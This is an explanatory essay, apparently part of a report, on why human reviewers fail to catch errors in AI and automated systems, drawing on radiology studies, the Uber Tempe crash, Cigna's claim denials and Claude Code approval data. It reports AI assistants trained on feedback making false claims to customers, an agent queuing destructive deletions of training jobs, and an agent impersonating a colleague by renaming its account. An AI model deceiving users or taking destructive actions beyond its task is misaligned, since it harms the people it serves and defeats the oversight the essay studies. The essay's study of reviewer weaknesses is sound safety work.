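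Training on human feedback can make false claims much more common when the person giving feedback cannot check the facts. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping assistants that had access to a product's features while the customer saw only its price. When an assistant's information showed that the product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed otherwise in 12% of cases before RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction and 68% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of claiming the product had it rose from 21% to 85%. The models' internal estimates of what was true changed much less than their claims. The models were small and are now old, and training for immediate satisfaction is close to a worst case. Still, a reviewer who saw only the conversation could not have distinguished the false claims from the true ones.

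### The AI's answer becomes the starting point

Reviewers rarely read a case without the AI's answer already on the screen, so they can miss errors that someone reading it afresh would see. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is one source of automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram themselves and presented these suggestions as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

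| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they did better than their colleagues but still gave the wrong category more often than the right one. The AI was simulated, so the study measures how readers respond to advice, not how any current system performs. It also compares good advice with bad advice, so part of each gap may come from good advice helping readers.

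*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with unaided reading, using a real commercial system. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with the software's marks. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71% of these unaided and 39% with the software, or roughly ten cancers against five or six. The software had only left these cancers unmarked, rather than giving a wrong answer for readers to accept, but that seems to have been enough to reassure them.

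The readers also made slightly fewer eye fixations in these cases, 0.44 a second compared with 0.47 unaided. This drop is small compared with the fall in detection, so looking less is probably only part of the explanation. The same readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the software had flagged, up from 21% unaided. The fall in detection and the rise in correctly cleared cases would both result if the readers had become more reluctant to call anything cancer, and this reluctance may account for some of the missed cancers.

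Another screening study suggests that a reviewer is better at removing an AI's false alarms than at finding what it missed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the mammogram. When the AI read first, the second reader raised overall accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8%, mostly by clearing healthy women. The share of cancers found rose only from 83.6% to 85.2%, a net recovery of about a tenth of the cancers the AI had missed. When a radiologist read first, the share rose from 84.3% to 90.7%, a recovery of about four-tenths. The set contained too few cancers to make these fractions precise, but the difference is worrying for anyone who relies on a reviewer to catch omissions.

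Experience helps, though it is hard to say how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this does not establish that experts are immune, and the experts in the mammography experiment clearly were not.

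People show this weakness with human advice too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under either label. It's usually sensible to give weight to good advice, but bad advice from the same source looks the same to a reviewer.

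Good advice can also bring large benefits. According to RSNA (2025), radiologists in another eye-tracking study detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that they spent more time looking at the areas the AI had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This shift would be harmful whenever the cancer was outside the flagged areas.

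### When a trusted system breaks down

Most reviewers see the same system day after day, so they might be expected to notice if it started to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 48 participants, published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students, 39.6% were residents and 22.9% were experienced doctors.

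Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that they would get advice from an AI system with 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited the advice so that it was correct for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the display also came from a different recording than the sound, as a further clue that something had broken.

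Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half had to classify it on their own first, and could revise their judgement after seeing the AI's answer.

Across both groups, assisted accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unassisted accuracy, measured in the participants who judged first, did not reliably decline. From the second block onwards, people did worse with the AI's help than without it. Only 12.5% of participants (six people) reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%.

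The participants partly corrected the failing AI. They were more accurate than it was in each of the last three blocks, and in the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they overruled it 58% of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have overruled it 50% of the time. When the AI was working well, they made the results worse. They scored 81% in the first block while the AI scored 90%, so they must have overruled between 10% and 21% of its correct answers.

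Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help, although radiologists often recommend it and Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes it as the easiest available protection against anchoring. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and in the last block those who judged first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at once. This gap is only weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had just 24 people and their scores varied widely. But the judge-first group's unassisted accuracy in that block was higher than 52%, so some of them must have heard the sound correctly and then changed their minds.

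This is easier to understand if we take the 96% figure at face value, as the participants presumably did. Suppose someone who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI will be right in about six of every seven disagreements, so the person should defer to it unless they have a strong reason not to. The number of disagreements should raise suspicion, though. This person should expect to disagree with the AI on about two in every ten sounds, but will disagree on about eight if the AI is always wrong. Noticing the difference requires keeping count, and each sound is presented as a separate question.

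The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own first answers fell during the experiment, although those answers did not become less accurate. This confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to question their own judgement. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found a related pattern among radiology residents. When residents changed only their confidence after seeing an AI's output, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed the rating itself, they gave that reason about as often as they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked.

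Some groups of experts are less easily swayed. In *EduPanel*, experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating contained a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, or fewer than 4% of the ratings, were misdirected. However, they revised a similar share (17%) where the AI was right, so they may have been reluctant to change their minds at all.

None of these experiments tests what happens when errors are both subtle and rare. The AI's advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and for 28 of the 60 cases in the study by Taib and colleagues. It was wrong for 20 of the 40 heart sounds, including half of the third block and all of the fourth. The low-prevalence effect would probably make subtle errors even harder to catch, since a reviewer who meets an error once in 500 cases has far less chance to discover that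 the system is unreliable. But researchers choose cases that will reveal an effect, so a typical error in ordinary work may be easier to see. The heart-sound experiment also combined a very fast decline with mismatched displays, so it can't separate the two effects in the last block.

### Flaws outside the reviewer's view

Even a careful reviewer will miss some errors, because the evidence is not in the case file. A model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

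A doctor who judged every alert correctly would have dismissed the false ones but could not have found the missed cases by reviewing alerts, because the model raised none for them. Doctors also saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to judge how the model was doing overall.

A flaw can be invisible even in the cases the reviewer sees. Sánchez also recounts an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past spending on each patient as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. When researchers simulated a version based on illness, the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A reviewer checking one patient's score against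 that patient's spending would have found nothing wrong. The error was in the choice of what to predict, and it showed up only when researchers compared groups of patients.

The reviewer may also be unable to perceive the pattern the AI used. A system trained on many thousands of scans may respond to a faint texture that no radiologist has learned to see, or to an irrelevant feature that happened to occur with cancer in its training data. Using the texture could make it better than the radiologist, while using the irrelevant feature could make it fail at a new hospital. In either case, the radiologist sees a high score on a scan that looks normal.

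The usual proposal for helping reviewers tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is to provide explanations. Many systems display a heat map of the areas that influenced the score. Pesapane warns that such a map doesn't show why those areas mattered, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Sánchez points out that explanations computed after a prediction only approximate what the model did, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Explanations may therefore increase reviewers' trust without making them better at detecting errors.

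How much this matters depends on how easily the reviewer can check the answer by other means. A doctor can check a spot flagged in a colonoscopy by looking at it, but a written diagnosis is harder to check. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases, and those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from a model that outscored them. Sánchez hypothesizes that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, checking the AI's answer takes a reviewer nearly as long as working out the case alone.

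## What happens when the system acts faster than a person can check?

Reviewers can run out of time in two ways. A single action may be over before anyone can react, as in a car crash. Or there may be enough time to read any one decision, but too many decisions for the reviewers to get through. An insurer with too many claims can hire more reviewers, but having more people watch the same car doesn't make any of them react faster.

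### One action too fast to stop

The 2018 death in Tempe is a well-documented example because the Uber test car recorded both its software and its safety driver. The times below come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

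| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back emergency braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
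| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk, and Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for that. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. When it did predict a collision, a built-in delay kept it from braking hard for one second. The engineers had added the delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms and the driver could take over if the danger was real. But the alert sounded only after the delay, 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, the same driver had taken three seconds to respond to an alert.

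The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A driver who relied on the alert would have had too little time to stop, and the experiments on automation complacency suggest that many people would come to rely on it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

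To work out how much warning a distracted driver needs, researchers usually measure the time between a car's request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 papers on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. One paper covered 520 cases with an average time of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another covered 1,143 cases from four car manufacturers, with an average of 1.14 seconds. Most distributions had a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others.

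The NTSB calculated that a driver in Tempe had to brake hard about two seconds before impact to stop in time. Someone who took 2.72 seconds to respond would therefore have needed a warning about 4.7 seconds before impact. The software had detected something by then, but it did not predict a collision until about 1.2 seconds before impact.

An earlier warning gives a person more time to act, but it rests on less evidence, so more of the warnings will be false. Liang, Calvert and van Lint conclude that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse when they have far too much. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they added the one-second delay. Waiting gave the software more evidence and avoided some false alarms, but it used up most of the time a person had to act.

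Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two car models with driver assistance on a closed track, in situations based on real crashes. Neither car issued a takeover request in any test, though there were sometimes other warnings. The researchers concluded that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering and 4.12 seconds to take over the braking. These figures are rough because they come from two experienced drivers who had been briefed on the tests. They may also include time the drivers had to spend waiting to see whether the car would respond.

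Automatic braking can work in less time than a person needs. Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving to avoid interference between the car's radar and Uber's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and cutting the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

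When Uber resumed testing, it left Volvo's system on and gradually removed the one-second delay. It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and it now put a second person back in each car. A new camera alerted that person when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. With these changes, Uber no longer depended on the driver alone to prevent a crash.

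Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent inside the company that tried to stop processes on roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the log would have had only a moment to read the commands, understand them and interrupt the agent. When actions are this fast, people can realistically help only by approving them in advance or undoing them afterwards, and some can't be undone.

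### More decisions than hours

A claims reviewer is limited by the average time per claim, not by reaction speed. That average is the total working time divided by the number of claims.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier examples employs five reviewers, each working eight hours a day. Together they have 14.4 seconds for each of the day's 10,000 claims. That may be enough time to notice a payment with an extra zero, but probably not to open the policy and find that the AI has applied last year's terms. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every claim would take 500 hours a day, the work of 63 people.

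Even 14.4 seconds is optimistic, because reviewers also have to deal with the claims they flag. The reviewer who objected readily in the first example flagged 515 claims a day. If the five reviewers together flag that many and each flag takes three minutes to write up, the write-ups will take almost 26 of their 40 hours, leaving about five seconds to read each claim. The easiest way to regain time is to flag fewer claims, which means letting more errors through.

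The reviewers could instead spend three minutes on each of 800 randomly chosen claims and leave the other 9,200 unread. If they caught 80% of the errors in those 800 claims, they would find about 1.3 errors a day. They would find as many by reading all 10,000 claims for 14.4 seconds each, even if they caught only 6.4% of the errors. So a quick look at everything can catch more errors than a careful look at a small random sample, even if the quick look misses most of them. The insurer won't know what share the quick look catches without testing it.

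More staff may be worth the money. Suppose a reviewer costs $50 an hour and, as before, each uncaught error costs the insurer $6,000. Going from 40 hours of review a day to 500 costs an extra $23,000 a day, so the extra review pays for itself if it catches at least four more of the 20 daily errors. But if a better AI makes only two errors a day, the extra review saves at most $12,000. As the AI improves, it becomes harder to justify paying people to read every claim carefully.

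When a person must approve each decision before it takes effect (a human in the loop), claims that reviewers don't have time to read wait in a queue. At three minutes per claim, that queue would grow by 9,200 claims a day. When the system acts unless a person intervenes (a human on the loop), its decisions on those claims take effect unread. A manager who won't accept either outcome or hire more reviewers can only ask the current ones to read faster.

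### 1.2 seconds per claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied claims through a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 at a time took about ten seconds.

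At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full time for the two months. Three minutes is a reasonable allowance. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, reported that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and that some medical directors complained they couldn't do a good job in that time. Those cases are probably harder than a bill for a routine test, though.

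The number of claims doesn't fully explain the speed of the reviews. ProPublica reported that one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who spent all their working hours in those two months on these claims would have had about 9.5 seconds for each, eight times the reported average.

Cost seems to be a large part of the explanation. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor then reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the PxDx list cost about the same, so Cigna had been paying for them without review. Signing denials in bulk made it worthwhile to refuse these claims. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each denial by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

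It also left patients to find the mistakes. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. One patient who appealed, himself a doctor, had been billed $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the patient's medical record and found that the test had been justified.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that it is used only after the patient has received treatment. Cigna also said on its website that it uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of those claims. Doctors' offices can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed jointly by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna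 called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim".

Whether or not PxDx counts as AI, its medical directors were reviewing a computer's output. Nobody has published how many of the denials were wrong, so the case is evidence of how long reviewers spent, but not of what share of errors they caught. A second may be enough for a doctor to confirm that two codes don't match, but the software has already compared them, so the doctor adds very little. The errors a doctor might catch are those where the patient's history justifies a test that the code does not. Former employees said the medical directors never saw the patient's records, and more time with the same codes would not have revealed those errors.

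The courts have not settled the dispute. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but let two others proceed, for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He drew on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked for more time to file briefs on whether the case can proceed as a class action, with the last due in March 2027. The court had previously set a trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit in Connecticut shares witnesses with this one.

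### Approving an agent's actions one by one

An AI agent can create both problems at once, because it acts quickly and takes many small steps. Developers have often dealt with the speed by making the agent stop and ask permission, but it may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. A programmer who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 daily requests would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day approving them.

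In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. The reviewer is usually the person using the agent, who is also trying to get something else done. Many users develop approval fatigue, which means that after a long run of routine requests they stop paying attention to what they are approving. This is a position paper based on earlier research and on developers' accounts of their own work. Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two papers are not independent support for the same view.

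In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic measured how well people catch a dangerous request. The test used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which asks permission before it runs commands on a user's computer. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it.

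Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had blocked. Combining the check with human review would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop could be a selection effect, since testers who click without reading get through 50 requests sooner, but approval fatigue probably caused at least part of it. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved most dangerous commands, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Most of them presumably expected the requests to be harmless, or had never planned to read them closely.

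A hit rate of 13.6% doesn't measure sensitivity by itself, and Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the testers. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands equally often, their d′ was about 0.8. The experts who checked ratings of teaching videos in *EduPanel* had a d′ of about 1.1, even though the errors they had to find were much less obvious. The comparison is rough because ordinary users are different people from the testers, and some of the commands they reject really are unwanted.

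The test has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. That month it announced that the automated check would replace most permission requests by default for individual and small-team subscribers. The testers were working in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose by approving everything. People whose own files are at risk might read the requests more carefully.

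The dangerous command was rare, and testers could dismiss it in a moment, but anyone who read it properly should have seen the problem. The test therefore mainly measured whether people read the requests. We can learn little from it about how well they would judge a harmful command that looked reasonable, though they would probably do no better.

Data from real users partly addresses the objection that the testers had nothing at stake. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not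 measure how often harm occurs overall.

### Why people read plans more carefully than commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. The high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are probably safe, but the difference is still striking.

People may read plans more carefully than permission requests for several reasons. Plans come up less often, so reading them takes up less of the day. They also describe what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone, whereas a command may contain options the user has never seen. And reading a plan is more likely to be useful, because people want to change about two in five plans but want to refuse only about three in 100 permission requests.

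The 39% isn't a hit rate either, because users may reject a safe plan when they have changed their mind or prefer another approach. An agent also may not follow a plan that the user has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users' employers may wrongly believe that a person approves every action.

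Human review of an agent's work can still succeed. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident in which a human reviewer caught a harmful code contribution by an AI agent. Reviewing a proposed code change is usually more like reading a plan than approving a command, because the reviewer sees the whole change and can take time over it.

### How much of an agent's work needs review

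The volume of an agent's steps is a problem largely because reviewers can't safely ignore most of them and check only the result. Mistakes often happen long before anyone can see their effects.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. The error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that would put the error around step 18 and the visible failure around step 85. A reviewer who looked only at the result would find the problem after dozens of further actions had built on it.

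In 72% of the runs, evidence that contradicted the error, such as a message or a search result, appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A person who read that evidence carefully might have caught the error, but would first have had to find the evidence among everything else the agents produced. Stopping the agents might not have been enough, either. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

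Claude, an AI model, did the analysis and rated its confidence as high for fewer than half the runs. The study covered only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or how much review a typical successful run needs. But most of the runs had an outside check, because human annotators had separately marked the step where each one went decisively wrong. In 37 of those 88 runs, Claude traced the error to an earlier step than the annotators had, so even people looking for the mistake may place it too late.

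Review gets harder when agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks. They also warn that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation can control. A reviewer can pause their own company's agent, but a supplier's agent may already have acted on the paused agent's last message.

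Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, only two of which changed anything outside the agent itself. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead of finding him in the directory, it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. A reviewer who had to approve only the new account name and the misdirected message would have had a reasonable chance of noticing that something was wrong, but might well have clicked through both if asked to approve all 98 actions.

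## Can pay or training keep reviewers alert?

A programmer who approves 98 harmless requests without checking them saves time and usually loses nothing. An employer could try to keep reviewers alert by paying them for accuracy or training them to expect mistakes. Both are harder than they sound, and paying for accuracy gets harder as the AI improves.

### Paying for correct results

If an employer pays reviewers for each correct decision and the AI is right 999 times in 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as one who checks carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, their research shows that the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

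Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use a simple model of effort that makes it easy to work out how sharply. The AI gets a share *p* of decisions wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error when there is one. Effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. If the employer pays *R* for a correct final result and nothing for a wrong one, the reviewer's average gain per decision is

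*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the expected payment at a rate of *pR* and raises the cost at a rate of *e*. The reviewer does best where the two are equal, which gives

*e* = *pR*.

The table shows what it takes to get an effort of 0.5, so that the reviewer catches half the errors.

| AI error rate | Pay per correct result | Average pay for approving everything | Average pay at *e* = 0.5 |
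|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.50 | 49.75 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.50 | 499.75 |

In every row, the reviewer earns 0.25 more by checking, enough to cover the 0.125 cost of the effort. But in the last row, the employer has to pay 499.50 for nothing to offer that 0.25.

For the insurer in the earlier examples, paying this way would cost far more than the errors do. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes, worth $2.50, to have an even chance of catching an error. With errors in 0.2% of claims, the insurer would have to pay about $5,000 for each correct claim, or $50 million a day. Its 20 daily errors cost $120,000 in total.

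No sensible company would pay that, so Bastani and Cachon expect some to delay adopting better AI, some to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, and some to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* by assuming that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Careful work then becomes more expensive to motivate, and companies may switch to low-paid jobs that demand little effort, even when careful work would create more value overall.

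Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is based only on accuracy, the average payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. When pay is proportional to the number of correct results, that payment grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, and checking only a random sample of the results doesn't help. Other accuracy-based schemes may be cheaper. For a reviewer who cares only about average earnings, the proven minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples.

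This result assumes a fixed number of decisions, and an employer can do much better by judging longer runs of work as errors become rarer. In the same model, with an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for 1,000 decisions without a mistake also produces an effort of 0.5, and costs the employer only 0.50 per decision on average. Reviewers would find this scheme frustrating, though, because someone who caught half the errors would still lose the bonus 39% of the time, while someone who approved everything would collect it 37% of the time.

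The model also assumes that pay cannot be negative. A fine of 500 for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as strongly as a reward of 500 for each correct result, and the employer would need to offer only about 0.375 per decision to make the job worth taking. But a single miss would cancel the pay for more than 1,300 decisions, so few people would accept such a job. Legal liability for misses can have a similar effect.

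Both schemes require the employer to find out which errors got through. If it could do that cheaply, it would hardly need the reviewer.

### A bonus for catching seeded errors

Yin and colleagues suggest paying for errors that the employer has planted. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer in a random share *ρ* of tasks and pays a bonus *b* each time the reviewer corrects one of these seeded errors. The reviewer cannot tell in advance which tasks are seeded, so has to check them all. With the same cost of effort as before, and a reviewer who cares about average earnings, the best effort is

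*e* = *ρb*.

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula. If the employer seeds 2% of tasks and pays a bonus of 25, effort is again 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5, or 0.25 per task, whether the AI fails once in ten decisions or once in a million. The employer also knows the right answer to every seeded task, so it can easily check the reviewer's answers.

For the insurer, this would mean seeding errors in 2% of claims and paying reviewers $500 for each one they correct. The bonuses would cost about $50,000 a day, and catching ten of the 20 real errors would save $60,000, so the scheme would be just worth running. But if the developers halved the AI's error rate, the bonuses would still cost $50,000, while catching half of the real errors would save only $30,000. Ignoring any basic wage and the cost of making the seeded errors, the insurer would do best to aim for a hit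 rate of 30% before the improvement and 15% after it. Seeded errors therefore stop the price of attention from rising as the AI gets better, but a company that only compares costs with savings will still pay for less attention.

The scheme also depends on reviewers behaving as the model assumes. Yin and colleagues tested their approach with survey and protein data, and estimated that it would cut the cost of collecting equally precise data by 70–80%. However, they simulated the workers with the same effort formula, so the experiments don't show how people would respond. Real reviewers may not know how common the seeded errors are, or may not think about average earnings. Some lapses are also involuntary. Mackworth's participants missed more double jumps after half an hour, and a bonus might have delayed this decline without preventing it.

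Reviewers must also be unable to tell seeded errors from real ones. If the insurer seeds only payments with an extra zero, a reviewer can collect every bonus by glancing at the totals and never open a policy. The most important errors may be ones the insurer hasn't thought of and so can't seed. Yin and colleagues suggest that employers who don't control the AI give reviewers tasks it is known to get wrong. Those errors should look more realistic, but adding these tasks makes the overall mix less representative.

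In the model, the reviewer earns the bonus only by giving the correct answer. If objecting were enough, a reviewer could flag every claim and collect every bonus. An employer whose reviewers only approve or object would therefore have to penalise false alarms, and to set the penalty it would have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### When effort isn't enough

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer who tries hard enough will find every error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that they could find only by understanding the rules for which figures counted.

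Half the participants could win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small or seemed too hard to win. The bonus was worth 7.5p on average, compared with a fee of £1.95 for the task, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a much larger bonus would help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that a bonus for correct ratings didn't improve overall accuracy, though it seemed to help with harder examples.

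Targeting the bonus may work better. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, calculate that a rational person should accept the answer of a less accurate AI if the gap in accuracy is smaller than the money value of avoiding the effort of thinking, divided by the extra pay for a right answer. If avoiding that effort is worth 1p and a right answer earns 6p more than a wrong one, it makes sense to defer to an AI that is up to about 17 percentage points less accurate than the person.

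They then tried three ways of paying 180 people to classify distorted images. Each person had five minutes for up to 30 images and could accept the AI's label or choose their own.

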